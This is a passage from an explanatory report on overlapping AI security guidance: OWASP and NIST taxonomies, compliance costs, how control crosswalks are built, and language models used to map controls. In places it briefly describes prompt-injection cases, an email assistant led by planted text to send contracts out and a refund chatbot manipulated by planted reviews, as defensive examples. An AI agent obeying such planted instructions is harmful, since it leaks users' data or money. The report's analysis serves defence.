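- **LLM06:** In OWASP's 2025 list this was excessive agency. In the 2026 order, as SC Media gives it, the sixth entry is unbounded consumption.

Glossaries help only if people consult the right one. Vassilev and colleagues call the terminology in their glossary a starting point and don't claim it is complete.

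An executive order of September 29, 2026 gave US federal agencies a new name for AI, "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The name already appears on the web page for NIST's planned *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST changed the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, but the page still uses both old and new terms. For example, one planned overlay is called "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI", while the title of its January outline uses "Predictive AI".

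Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, but under the order, SI also includes spam filters. The new term doesn't change any safeguard, but a company outside government could easily assume that overlays for "Super Intelligence Systems" don't apply to its email assistant. Two of the five planned overlays, those for generative assistants and single agents, could apply to it.

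### Which differences would change what a defender does

One way to judge a difference is to swap the labels and ask whether the security team would act differently. If a report on the stolen contracts used "exfiltration" instead of "disclosure", the team would still look for the same messages. Using "SI" for "AI" or "model theft" for "model extraction" is equally harmless once people know about the substitution.

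Whether a team classifies an attack by its technique or by the weakness it exploits can change the response. A team that files the email attack under prompt injection may buy a filter that looks for hidden text. A team that files it under excessive agency will probably stop the assistant from sending mail without confirmation. Confirmation can work even when the filter misses an instruction, and it gives the employee a chance to notice the wrong Alex. *aiAuthZ* shows the same split. Its safeguard against indirect prompt injection is to give text in a message no authority, and its safeguard against data theft through an agent's web tools is a list of permitted addresses.

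The developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is another useful description of the email assistant, though it isn't in any of the ten entries. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* includes it among its threat catalogs. The trifecta is the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The assistant has all three because it can open the mailbox, read strangers' messages and send mail. Removing any one would block this attack. For example, the assistant's developers could let it summarize all mail but send only to colleagues.

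Finer distinctions between attacks matter when they change whom the team is protecting. Limiting what the user's account can do makes sense after a direct prompt injection, but after an indirect one the user is usually the victim, and suspending their account would punish them. By contrast, a team that has downloaded a tampered model needs to replace the model and check its source, whichever of NIST's three codes for model poisoning the team chooses.

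Differences in scope can have the largest effect, because they may determine whether anyone works on a problem. If a company builds its test plan from NIST's taxonomy alone, nobody will be responsible for testing whether the assistant sends contracts to the wrong person.

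## What does the overlap cost organizations?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much money or staff time organizations spend on dealing with overlapping AI security guidance. The closest evidence comes from a study that merged thousands of recommendations to remove repetition, and from what companies have told the US government about cybersecurity rules in general.

### Five kinds of cost

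The retailer with the refund chatbot would face five costs, which grow for different reasons:

| Cost | What the retailer has to do | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading | Work out which of the Five Eyes papers apply to its chatbot | The number of documents |
| Choosing | Decide whether to plan its tests around OWASP's list or MITRE ATLAS | The number of documents on the same subject |
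| Translating | Record the refund trick under several sets of codes | The number of vocabularies that its customers and auditors use |
| Repeating evidence | Show the chatbot's permissions to an auditor, a certifier and a customer | The number of outside reviewers |
| Following new versions | Check whether the codes in last year's test report still mean the same thing | How often publishers revise their documents |

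Reading a standard can take longer than its page count suggests, because standards refer to other standards. Schiff describes a "rabbit hole" in which one standard lists others that an organization must or should follow, and those have lists of their own. Schiff thinks many organizations never follow the whole chain.

Some of the documents also cost money. The final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 costs at least €233.60. Most companies can afford that, but they have to pay before they can find out whether the draft adds anything to NIST's free taxonomy.

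Attempts to reduce the overlap can give organizations more guidance to read. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), the technology vendor Cisco criticizes the "fragmented landscape of security guidance" and proposes its own framework.

Schiff warns of "decision paralysis" and expects busy organizations to settle for whichever standard is simplest, most popular or most binding, which may not be the best one. Schiff's main example is a series of more than a dozen IEEE projects on AI ethics, which has no tool to help organizations choose among them. This is an argument about likely behavior, and Schiff did not measure how organizations choose.

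Departments in the same company may also choose different frameworks. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, security teams may extend their ISO/IEC 27001 work to ISO/IEC 42001, while risk and engineering teams adopt NIST's AI RMF and lawyers interpret the EU AI Act in isolation. The company then keeps separate AI system inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports. The retailer could record the refund trick in two registers but the fix in only one. Elad Schulman, who runs the security vendor Lasso Security, makes a similar complaint in SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, but gives no figures for the cost.

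New versions cause the most trouble for detailed advice. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) call such advice a "moving target" for both its writers and its users, and expect broad principles to last longer. For example, the principle of limiting an account's access is decades old, while OWASP's code LLM06 changed its meaning from one edition to the next.

### Why small organizations pay more

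Reading guidance documents, choosing among them and keeping up with new versions takes about as long in a small company as in a large one. If this work takes 80 hours a year, it uses 4% of the time of a company's only security employee, who works 2,000 hours a year, but 0.2% of the time of a team of 20.

The one employee may not work on security full time. *What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the person in charge of AI at a small company will often handle risk management, compliance and ethics too. CSET finds that most guidance implicitly assumes abundant resources, and it worries that small companies will either give up the benefits of AI or adopt it without adequate protection. It advises them to prioritize controlling their data, protecting their infrastructure and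 testing the model. Leaders of small companies can, however, see more of what is going on and change course faster than leaders of large ones.

Other sources also describe a heavier burden on smaller organizations, though none quantifies it. A literature review, *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026), finds that rigid documentation and oversight requirements weigh disproportionately on small and medium-sized firms. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an expert discussion in which some participants thought that reconciling overlapping obligations was hardest for smaller organizations and public-sector users of AI.

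The amount of translation and repeated evidence depends on how many customers, regulators and countries a company deals with. Large companies usually have more of all three, but they also have compliance departments. A small supplier with several large customers is probably in the worst position, because it has many reviewers to satisfy and few people to do the work.

### How CSET turned 7,741 recommendations into 258

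CSET tried to do the reading and sorting once so that organizations would not each have to. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) merged more than 7,000 recommended practices (7,741, according to CSET's 2026 follow-up) from 52 documents into a single framework of 258 recommendations. The documents came from government agencies, standards bodies, industry associations, universities and think tanks, among others.

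The researchers used a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods, which included clustering the recommendations, and then validated the resulting framework. They sorted the 258 recommendations into 34 topics under five headings, which CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"* lists in full:

- **Governance** has eight topics, such as supply chain, training, and audit and compliance.
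- **Safety** has ten, including fairness, testing and model safeguards.
- **Security** also has ten, including access control, network security and physical security.
- **Privacy** has two: running a privacy program and handling personal information.
- **Detection and response** has four, such as audit logging and incident response.

Each recommendation also has an "AI score", which shows how much of its content came from guidance written specifically for AI. A low score means the recommendation comes mostly from older advice on cybersecurity, privacy or risk management, so an organization with an established security program may already follow it. The score does not measure importance. A recommendation to restrict what accounts can do might score low but still protect the retailer from the refund trick better than many AI-specific measures.

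CSET estimates that an organization would otherwise need more than 900 recommendations from seven or more frameworks to come close to the same scope.

### What the ratio shows

The 258 merged recommendations replace 7,741 originals, an average of 30 each. This is strong evidence that publishers keep returning to the same subjects, but it does not mean that 29 out of every 30 recommendations are useless.

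Merged items can differ in important ways. On access control, for example, the Five Eyes agencies advised least privilege in 2023 and a fresh authorization check at every agent request in 2026. Merging the two is reasonable, but a company that runs agents needs the later advice in full. The ratio also depends on how finely the researchers chose to divide the subject. The ratio would have been 15 if they had stopped at 516 recommendations.

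The ratio also doesn't show how much reading an organization saves, because hardly anyone would read all 52 documents. CSET's other estimate, a reduction from more than 900 recommendations to 258, or about 3.5 to one, is more realistic. But it applies only to an organization that wants the full scope, from fairness to physical security. A team that only wants to know how attackers manipulate chatbots could start with OWASP's list.

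CSET's merged framework is longer than what some organizations would otherwise have read. The 52 documents average about 149 recommendations each, so a company that planned to follow only one would probably have more to do under the merged framework, although it would also get broader coverage.

Much of the duplication has little to do with AI. Most of CSET's ten security topics, such as network security and vulnerabilities, would appear in any general security program. Crichton and colleagues (2026) describe AI models as software systems at their core and advise organizations to reuse existing processes where possible. A company that already has these processes can skip much of the repeated advice, but a start-up without them has to work through it.

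Removing the overlap would also leave other costs in place. The 2026 follow-up names five problems with AI guidance:

- There is too much of it.
- It comes from scattered sources that overlap and sometimes conflict.
- Its language is often hard to understand.
- It sets goals without explaining how to meet them.
- It gives the same advice to very different organizations.

CSET's merged framework helps with the first three. The researchers gathered more than 1,200 further resources to supply the missing practical detail. They acknowledge that the one-size-fits-all problem remains. The framework also goes out of date quickly, as they published it in September 2025, before the agencies' paper on agents, OWASP's 2026 list and the final version of ISO/IEC 27090 came out.

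### What companies say about cybersecurity rules

The best available evidence on time and money is about cybersecurity regulation in general. In August 2023, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) asked for comments on overlapping rules. The 86 responses, many from associations, represented more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organizations. According to ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024), a financial industry body reported that many security chiefs in the sector spend between 30% and more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. A defense industry association warned that inconsistent rules keep smaller contractors out of the market because they can't afford to maintain several compliance schemes.

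The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, heard similar complaints from 12 industry representatives in May 2025. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) reports that "a few" of them, which in GAO's usage means two to four, said compliance takes upwards of 50% of their staff's time. A few also said some organizations spend tens of millions of dollars on it. One said as many as seven auditors could ask an organization in their sector for the same information. The burden varied widely, with one participant citing 13 regulations and another only one.

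These estimates come from people whose organizations would benefit from simpler rules, and they cover all compliance work, only part of which is duplication. If a security chief spends half the week on compliance, overlap takes up 10% of the week if a fifth of that work is duplication, and 40% if four-fifths is. Neither ONCD nor GAO reports the actual share. Some compliance work also improves security, and a few of the GAO panelists said that executives had been reluctant to invest in cybersecurity before there were rules.

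GAO later counted the rules itself. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) identifies 117 federal regulations from 37 agencies, 80 of which require companies to report to the government:

| What companies must report | Number of regulations |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incidents | 48 |
| Security plans or other technical information | 52 |
| Reviews, audits or assessments | 25 |

Some regulations appear in more than one row. GAO calls these requirements "potentially duplicative". The word "potentially" matters because a financial services company, for example, may be subject to only some of the fifteen incident-reporting rules in that sector. GAO did not estimate how many hours the reports take.

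Companies often don't know what compliance costs them. In a survey reported by Security Magazine, 66.3% of organizations did not measure the operational cost of managing compliance, and larger organizations were even less likely to measure it. Vendors of compliance software run many surveys on this subject, so exact percentages call for some caution. For example, the *2025 State of Continuous Controls Monitoring Report* (Bedigian, 2025), published by the vendor RegScale, asked almost 200 members of a society for security chiefs about compliance spending. Total compliance spending is not the same as the cost of overlap.

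The main weakness of the analogy is that regulations are binding and most AI security guidance is voluntary. No regulator will fine the retailer for ignoring ATLAS, so AI guidance should take up a much smaller share of staff time. However, its terms are less settled and its documents change faster, so each one probably takes more work to translate and keep up with. The analogy works best for repeated requests for evidence, because answering the same question seven times takes as long whether a law or a contract requires it.

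### Does the work need doing only once?

There is a good case that the overlap is less of a burden than it looks. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize broadly agreed that the number of AI governance documents is not a problem in itself, and that some fragmentation is natural while people work toward shared norms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compared several AI frameworks and concluded that they complement each other by serving different needs. Companies also don't necessarily want one set of rules for everyone. R Street (2024), a think tank, reviewed the same 86 responses to ONCD and found that most of the organizations preferred rules tailored to their sector.

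Many safeguards also satisfy several documents. If the retailer requires a person to approve any refund above $50, that one safeguard addresses OWASP's entry on excessive agency, applies the idea of least privilege from SP 800-53 and follows the Five Eyes agencies' advice on human approval. Repetition can even be useful, since CSET suggests using its framework to identify the practices most prominent across the 52 documents and give them priority.

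The argument is weaker for evidence. Some compliance software lets a company answer a question once and reuse the answer for several frameworks, but this can also spread a mistake. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examined two EU-funded platforms of this kind for small firms, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE. When a user saves an answer, the software copies it and the supporting document to every linked question, whether the link is direct or runs through a chain of other links.

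Kekatos and colleagues estimate that one answer supports 1 + *k*(*F* − 1) claims, where *F* is the number of frameworks and *k* is the average number of links between a question and those in other frameworks. With four frameworks and a *k* of 3, one answer supports 10 claims. They put *k* between 2 and 5 for the kind of questions they studied, which gives 7 to 16 claims.

In their example, a company answers yes when asked whether its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan report. The software copies the yes to three more questions, the last of which asks whether the company's products are free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. If the scan covered only one of a product's three components, all four answers rest on the same incomplete evidence. A copied answer can be wrong even if the first answer is correct, because a company can list a vulnerability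 in its risk assessment and still sell the product without fixing it.

Kekatos and colleagues inspected the software but did not study its users, so they show how such errors could spread but not how often they do. Their criticism has some credibility because it includes their own projects' platforms, which they rated among the most exposed of 13 tools. They call the exposure a trade-off because copying answers saves small firms time. Requiring a separate sign-off for each copied answer would reduce the risk but bring back some of the work.

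### Can organizations ignore voluntary guidance?

Organizations can ignore most voluntary documents until someone they depend on asks for one by name. The retailer's business customer wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and if the customer's purchasing rules require one, excellent OWASP test results are no substitute. Schiff notes more generally that an outside auditor who measures a product against a voluntary standard imposes a kind of market discipline, even though no law requires compliance.

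Customers then largely decide which documents a company follows. Schiff notes that a certificate that helps a company in Europe may be of little use in East Asia, so a company that sells in both may need two. A retailer that sells only to the public could follow one free list carefully and ignore the rest. Once it supplies other businesses, each new contract can require a document that it could previously ignore.

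## How is a crosswalk built, and what does a link in it mean?

A crosswalk can save a company from answering the same question under several frameworks, but only if the company knows what each link means. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for making crosswalks in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, usually cited as NIST IR 8477. They point out that many crosswalks only show that two entries are related, so users still have to read both documents to find out how.

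### From two documents to a published table

One unusually well-documented crosswalk is by Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*. They linked techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK to P-SSCRM, a framework of 73 tasks for securing the software supply chain. It isn't specific to AI, but the steps are the same:

1. **Fix the versions.** Hamer and colleagues used ATT&CK 16.1 and P-SSCRM 1.01. Codes such as OWASP's LLM06 can change meaning between editions.
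2. **Choose the unit on each side.** SP 800-53 has 20 families of controls, and some controls have enhancements of their own. Linking to families is quick but vague, while linking at the lowest level can take more time than anyone has. Hamer and colleagues linked ATT&CK's 203 techniques and left out its 453 sub-techniques.
3. **State the purpose.** Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to write down who will use the crosswalk and why, which kinds of entry it links, in which direction, and how complete it will be. They recommend including only the strongest direct links, because a table with every faint connection is of little use.
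4. **Propose links.** Hamer and colleagues used four methods. They followed existing crosswalks from one framework to the next, asked a language model, worked through ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, and read 106 reports on three real attacks. This produced 4,458 different candidates, and they kept the 251 that at least three methods had proposed.
5. **Give each link a type and a reason.** In this crosswalk all links have the same type, which is that the task mitigates the technique. Other crosswalks need several types.
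6. **Have someone else check.** Scarfone and colleagues advise asking other specialists to review a sample before the mapper does the rest. When Hamer and colleagues extended their crosswalk, two researchers separately judged 437 more candidates. They disagreed on 26, which a third researcher helped to settle, and the team added 79 links.
7. **Publish with a date and a version number.** The extended crosswalk is version 1.1, dated August 3, 2026, and comes with a list of changes.

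Version 1.1 has links for 136 of the 203 techniques. The other 67 may still have defenses, because the extension covered only techniques used in the three attacks. A blank in a crosswalk can mean that no match exists or that nobody looked for one, so it helps if mappers mark which one applies.

### NIST's types of relationship

NIST accepts crosswalks in three styles. The simplest, a concept crosswalk, lists pairs of related items without describing the relationship. It suits mappers who have little time or only want to point readers to more information.

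A supportive relationship mapping shows whether one entry helps to achieve another. The main types are "supports" and "is supported by", and the mapper can add one of three properties. In the retailer's case:

- **Example of:** Requiring approval for large refunds is one way to limit fraud, but there are others.
- **Integral to:** Checking that the goods came back is a necessary part of verifying a return.
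- **Precedes:** The retailer has to list the chatbot's tools before it can decide which ones to restrict.

This style also has types for entries that are identical in wording, equivalent in meaning, contradictory or unrelated.

A set theory relationship mapping compares what two entries contain. It has five types:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content, though perhaps in different words |
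| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has content that the other lacks |
| No relationship | A and B have nothing in common |

Each link in this style also needs a syntactic, semantic or functional reason. A syntactic reason is based on comparing only the wording of the two entries, a semantic reason on comparing their meaning, and a functional reason on comparing what happens when someone carries out each entry.

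The type of a link can depend on whether two entries are compared by their wording (syntactically) or their meaning (semantically). Scarfone and colleagues compare an entry in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework on credentials for "devices, users, and processes" with one in its Privacy Framework on credentials for "individuals, processes, and devices". Syntactically, the two only intersect, because each has a word that the other lacks. Semantically, they are equal if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in both documents.

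Software can convert most set theory links to supportive ones, such as "subset of" to "supports (integral to)". It can't convert "intersects with", because that type doesn't show which content the entries share. A specialist has to review the pair again or reduce the relationship to a plain link.

### Reading one published row

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a free catalogue of controls that its publisher links to more than 200 laws and frameworks. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) links it to NIST's generative AI profile, which applies the AI RMF to generative systems. The table for the profile starts with this row:

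| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| NIST entry | GOVERN 1.1: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented" |
| SCF control | CPL-01: identify and put in place the controls required by law, regulation or contract |
| Reason | Functional |
| Type | Intersects with |
| Strength | 5 |

The row means that carrying out GOVERN 1.1 achieves some of the same results as carrying out CPL-01, but each also achieves something the other doesn't. The strength of 5 is in the middle of the table's range of 0 to 10.

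The row doesn't list the differences between the two entries, but their wording suggests what they are. GOVERN 1.1 covers only AI and includes documentation, while CPL-01 covers every area of law, as well as contracts. A company that already follows CPL-01 therefore can't assume it has met GOVERN 1.1. It should check whether its legal records include the rules on AI.

Other rows are more decisive. SCF classes NIST's suggested test plan for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities as a subset of SCF's own control on AI testing, with a strength of 10. The entry for NIST's list of factors for setting risk levels is "No applicable SCF control". That entry is useful because it shows someone looked for a match and found none.

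### Mapping excessive agency to least privilege

Suppose the retailer's testers report excessive agency, and the auditor wants to know which control in SP 800-53 applies. The obvious candidate is AC-6, least privilege.

A crosswalk could be built for developers who find excessive agency and need to know which SP 800-53 controls reduce it. Its unit would be one whole entry on OWASP's side and one control on NIST's side. NIST's access control family would be too broad a unit because it also covers matters such as failed logins.

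Excessive agency is a risk and least privilege is a safeguard, so neither can contain the other. The mapper can solve this by restating the risk as the result that a developer wants, which is an AI system with no more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. With a functional reason, the link is then "intersects with", as these cases show:

| Situation | Excessive agency? | Least privilege? |
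|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's account can issue refunds of any size | Yes | Yes |
| The chatbot issues small refunds that nobody approves | Yes, if the task needs approval | No |
| The chatbot has a tool for deleting orders that it never needs | Yes | Partly |
| A warehouse worker's login can open payroll files | No | Yes |

The gap in the second row is the most important one for the retailer. A limit of $50 per refund could satisfy least privilege, but planted reviews might still trigger 1,000 refunds of $40 each. Preventing that requires a limit on the chatbot's autonomy, such as human approval or an automatic check that the goods came back. The third row needs another link, to CM-7 (least functionality), which covers removing functions a system doesn't need.

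In the supportive style, the mapper would record that AC-6 supports the desired result and is integral to it, since a developer can't remove excess permissions without applying least privilege. This version is more useful to a developer who wants to know what to do, while the set theory version is better for an auditor who wants to know what remains uncovered. Neither shows the gap by itself, so the mapper should add a note such as "AC-6 does not require approval of permitted actions".

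### Why links can't simply be chained

Connecting two frameworks through a third can produce misleading links. Suppose one framework has an entry on the permissions of an AI agent's tools, another has an entry on password rules, and both entries fall within "access control" in the third. Software that follows the two links would connect tool permissions to password rules, although neither covers the other and a stronger password would not stop the retailer's chatbot from issuing a refund.

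Whether a chain works depends on the types of its links. The results below follow from set theory, provided that both links use the same version of the middle entry and the same kind of reason:

| A to the middle entry | Middle entry to B | What follows for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any type | The same type as the second link |
| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of B |
| Superset of | Superset of | A is a superset of B |
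| Subset of | No relationship | No relationship |
| Superset of | Subset of | They overlap, but the type is unknown |
| Subset of | Superset of | Nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing |

Tool permissions and password rules are an example of the sixth row. The last row matters most in practice because "intersects with" is so common, accounting for 36 of the 38 rows on the first page of SCF's table for the generative AI profile. Crosswalker's *Pairwise vs. Synthetic Spine*, an unsigned design note for a mapping tool, lists only an overlap or nothing as the result of chaining two such links. That is too narrow, because A could also contain B, fall within it or equal it. For example, two identical entries can each partly overlap the same middle entry.

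Mappers also need to be careful with supportive links. Scarfone and colleagues warn them not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. Kekatos and colleagues' example, in which one scan report backs up four answers, shows what can happen when mappers chain links carelessly.

Hamer and colleagues tried chaining on a large scale. They found 183 existing crosswalks among relevant frameworks and 125 possible routes from ATT&CK to P-SSCRM, but only 17 of these routes had usable data. One chain, through SP 800-53 and NIST's guidance on secure software, linked the theft of unsecured credentials to automated security scanning. That link isn't in their published crosswalk, so fewer than three of their four methods must have proposed it.

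Overall agreement among the four methods was only 0.1, barely better than chance. A chained link is therefore a suggestion for someone to check, though the result doesn't show that chaining was the worst of the four.

### Pairwise and hub designs

Linking every pair of *n* frameworks directly requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, or 300 for 25 frameworks. If one of the 25 serves as a hub and the rest link only to it, 24 crosswalks are enough. A separate hub such as SCF would require 25.

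A hub saves a lot of labor. Crosswalker cites an estimate from ComplianceForge, a company closely tied to SCF, that linking one new document to SCF takes one person between a week and a month. If every crosswalk took that long, one person would need roughly six to 25 years to build 300 and between six months and two years to build 24. A hub also makes updates easier, because a new edition of one framework affects one crosswalk instead of 24, although a new edition of the hub affects all 24.

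Hubs are in use. Open Security Architecture's *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks* uses SP 800-53 as its hub and offers 8,604 links for free. A NIST tool derives links between two documents through a NIST document that the user chooses, and it labels those links as derived.

A hub can also be the only practical way to make a comparison. Farinha (2026), in *AppSec Core*, first tried to compare a software security manual with each outside source in turn. This failed because the sources divided the subject in different ways, so Farinha wrote a common model and compared the manual and 31 sources with it. Ten of the sources were about AI systems or agents. But Farinha does not offer the resulting links as a crosswalk among the sources.

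That caution is justified because a hub loses detail. Someone who compares two frameworks directly can note that their entries match for automated accounts but differ for new employees. If both entries are linked through one general hub control, there is no obvious place to record that difference. The hub's categories also limit what users can find. If it has one entry for access control, users can't look up tool permissions separately from passwords.

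The hub's owner influences everyone who relies on it by deciding which frameworks to include, how finely to divide the subject and when to change the wording. *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025), from the Secure Controls Framework (SCF), lists control GOV-01 as the "Cybersecurity & Data Protection Governance Program". By March 2026, SCF had renamed the control the "Security, Compliance & Resilience Program" and reworded its description, but both of its links in the GOVERN 1.1 and 1.2 rows kept the same type and strength. Those links may still be right, but a user would have to check them.

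Running a hub can also bring commercial benefits. ComplianceForge sells policy templates, and its *NCP 2026.2* describes set theory crosswalks as the authoritative basis for deciding which policies a client needs. This doesn't make the links wrong, but a company that profits from a hub has a reason to keep customers dependent on it. SCF reduces that danger by letting people download its data, so they could keep using an old copy if the project closed. A government hub has a different bias. A crosswalk in NIST's catalogue has a NIST document on one side, so other publishers have to describe their work in relation to NIST's.

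### Machine-readable formats

Software can use a crosswalk reliably only if each part of a link has its own field. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that some AI risk taxonomies exist only as text in papers, so a mapper has to copy out the entries first. It contrasts these with newer, machine-readable taxonomies.

Three formats are the most relevant:

| Format | Original purpose | What a link contains |
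|---|---|---|
| OLIR | Linking documents to NIST publications | Both entries, the relationship, the reason and an optional strength |
| OSCAL | Describing security controls and assessments | Both entries, the relationship, the reason, a confidence score and the people responsible |
| SSSOM | Sharing links between scientific vocabularies | Both entries, the relationship and how the mapper established it; optionally the author, date and confidence |

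NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) describes Online Informative References (OLIRs) as a standardized way of expressing relationships between documents. Specialists fill in a NIST template, and NIST checks it against the program's requirements. Drafts then go through a 30-day public comment period, according to NIST's *Informative Reference Catalog*. In February 2026, P-SSCRM (2026) announced that NIST had accepted its crosswalk to NIST's guidance on secure software. NIST says that people can use outside submissions where no government-authored one exists, and that naming a commercial product does not imply endorsement.

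OSCAL, also from NIST, covers whole catalogues of controls and selections from them, so a company could keep its crosswalks and security plans in compatible files. Its mapping format was still in development when Crosswalker described it. SSSOM's usual link types are exact, close, broad, narrow and related matches, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) uses the same five for its crosswalk. For each category, that crosswalk's summary table shows only the best match among the subcategories, so a single strong link can make the whole category look well covered.

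A valid file can still contain wrong links. Farinha's model passed its automated checks with no violations, but those checks only covered its structure. Farinha had made some links with the help of scripts and reviewed them, but later judged 17% of a sample of 30 to be wrong.

### Language models as mappers

Researchers have tested several kinds of model on mapping, with mixed results:

| Test | Model | Task | Result |
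|---|---|---|---|
| Farinha | A small model that compares the meaning of texts | Link security sources to a common model | 63% of 30 sampled links wrong |
| *SMSI* | SecureBERT, trained on security text | Find controls for 94 ATT&CK techniques | A correct control in the top ten for about 80% |
| Hamer and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Decide whether a task mitigates a technique | Same answer as people for 82% of 150 pairs |
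| Semitsu and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Score the similarity of policy documents from 0 to 5 | 1 to 2 points from the experts' scores on average |

The percentages aren't comparable. *SMSI* (2026) counted a success if a correct control appeared among ten suggestions, which helps a specialist choosing from a list but isn't accurate enough for automatic links. Its answer key was an existing crosswalk, so any errors in that crosswalk would affect the score. Further training on crosswalk data made SecureBERT much worse, probably because there was too little data.

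Hamer and colleagues' 82% is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the 150 pairs were real links. Most combinations of a technique and a task are unrelated, so a model that always answered no could get a high score. The team chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it cost only 3% as much as the other models they tested, and they accepted its suggestions only if at least two other methods agreed.

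Farinha gives an example of a misleading agreement score. In earlier work, links based on text similarity seemed to agree with SCF's links for 97% of 355 items. But the test counted any shared subject area as agreement, and each item's links covered about half of the ten areas. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, the score was still 97%. Agreement fell to 10% on a stricter test that required the same closest match on both sides.

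*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compares ten policy documents under 15 headings. Three experts scored two of the document pairs. The gap between human and machine scores depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of expert, so a company could get a different crosswalk just by switching models. The researchers recommend combining several models and having people review the results.

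The experts didn't always agree with each other either. For example, they scored one pair of documents 0, 2 and 3 on security. They had seen machine-written summaries before scoring, which may have made their scores more alike. The models had no detailed scoring guide or examples, so better instructions might have brought their scores closer to the experts'.

None of the four tests used a leading model from late 2026 as the mapper, so current models may do much better. The tests also don't show how well any model can choose among NIST's five set theory types, which is harder than deciding whether two entries are related.

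Checking a crosswalk may now take longer than drafting it. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, notes that a language model can produce a complete mapping in minutes, with a plausible reason for every link. Because wrong links come with plausible reasons too, a reviewer has to check each link against both documents. At two minutes per link, reviewing a set of links as large as Open Security Architecture's would take about 287 hours.

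## Which crosswalks exist, and how reliable are they?

Governments, volunteer groups, vendors and individuals all publish crosswalks for AI security. They generally say more about how many documents they have linked than about who checked the links.

### The main crosswalks

One of the broadest crosswalks is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). It connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act and documents from NIST and ISO. OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a specific risk, look for gaps in coverage and turn OWASP's advice into a security program.

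The documentation for an earlier version, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* 2.0.0, describes 41 entries from the 2025 LLM list, the agentic list and the 21 data security risks. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI, created the crosswalk. Its 67 mapping files each link one list to one framework. A developer at the retailer could open the file for the LLM list and ISO/IEC 42001, find excessive agency and read which controls address it. The increase from 41 entries to 51 matches the size of one more top-ten list, possibly the 2026 LLM list.

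In Appendix A of that 2026 list, OWASP maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, according to SC Media. OWASP also offers a two-way mapping between its agentic list and AIUC-1, a certification framework for AI agents. Another OWASP project, OpenCRE, defines common security requirements and links each one to the relevant sections of many standards.

Most of the crosswalks on NIST's page come from other organizations, including Microsoft, the University of California, Berkeley, the US standards committee INCITS, and public bodies in Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Nearly all of them map the AI RMF or its generative AI profile to another document, so they cover AI risk in general more than attacks. The most recent ones are from August 2025.

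Some of these crosswalks only list matching items. IMDA (2025), Singapore's media and technology regulator, links NIST's generative AI profile to its own testing framework, AI Verify, in a two-column table. For example, it lists NIST's code GV-1.3-003 beside "Safety 4.4.1" without giving a relationship type or a reason for the match.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, links its Risk Map, a catalogue of AI risks and controls, to other frameworks. Google donated the original data (CoSAI, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). In November 2025, CoSAI completed a first set of links from 15 risks and eight controls to ATLAS, the AI RMF, OWASP's 2025 LLM list and STRIDE, an older Microsoft scheme that sorts software threats into six categories (CoSAI, 2025).

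Other projects start from controls or from a company's own risk taxonomy. MITRE's SAFE-AI links threats in ATLAS to controls in SP 800-53, which is the connection the retailer's auditor wants. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a control catalogue with links to other standards. IBM's AI Atlas Nexus is open-source software that connects IBM's risk taxonomy to several others.

The table compares six crosswalks, including the Secure Controls Framework's table for NIST's generative AI profile.

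| Crosswalk | What it connects | What a link shows | Date or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, industry frameworks | 51 AI risks and 25 frameworks | Controls that address a risk | September 2026 |
| OWASP, Appendix A | Ten LLM risks and nine frameworks | Matching entries | 2026 LLM list |
| OWASP, AIUC-1 | Ten agent risks and AIUC-1's requirements | Matches in both directions | December 2025 agentic list |
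| IMDA | NIST's generative AI profile and AI Verify | Paired codes | May 2025 |
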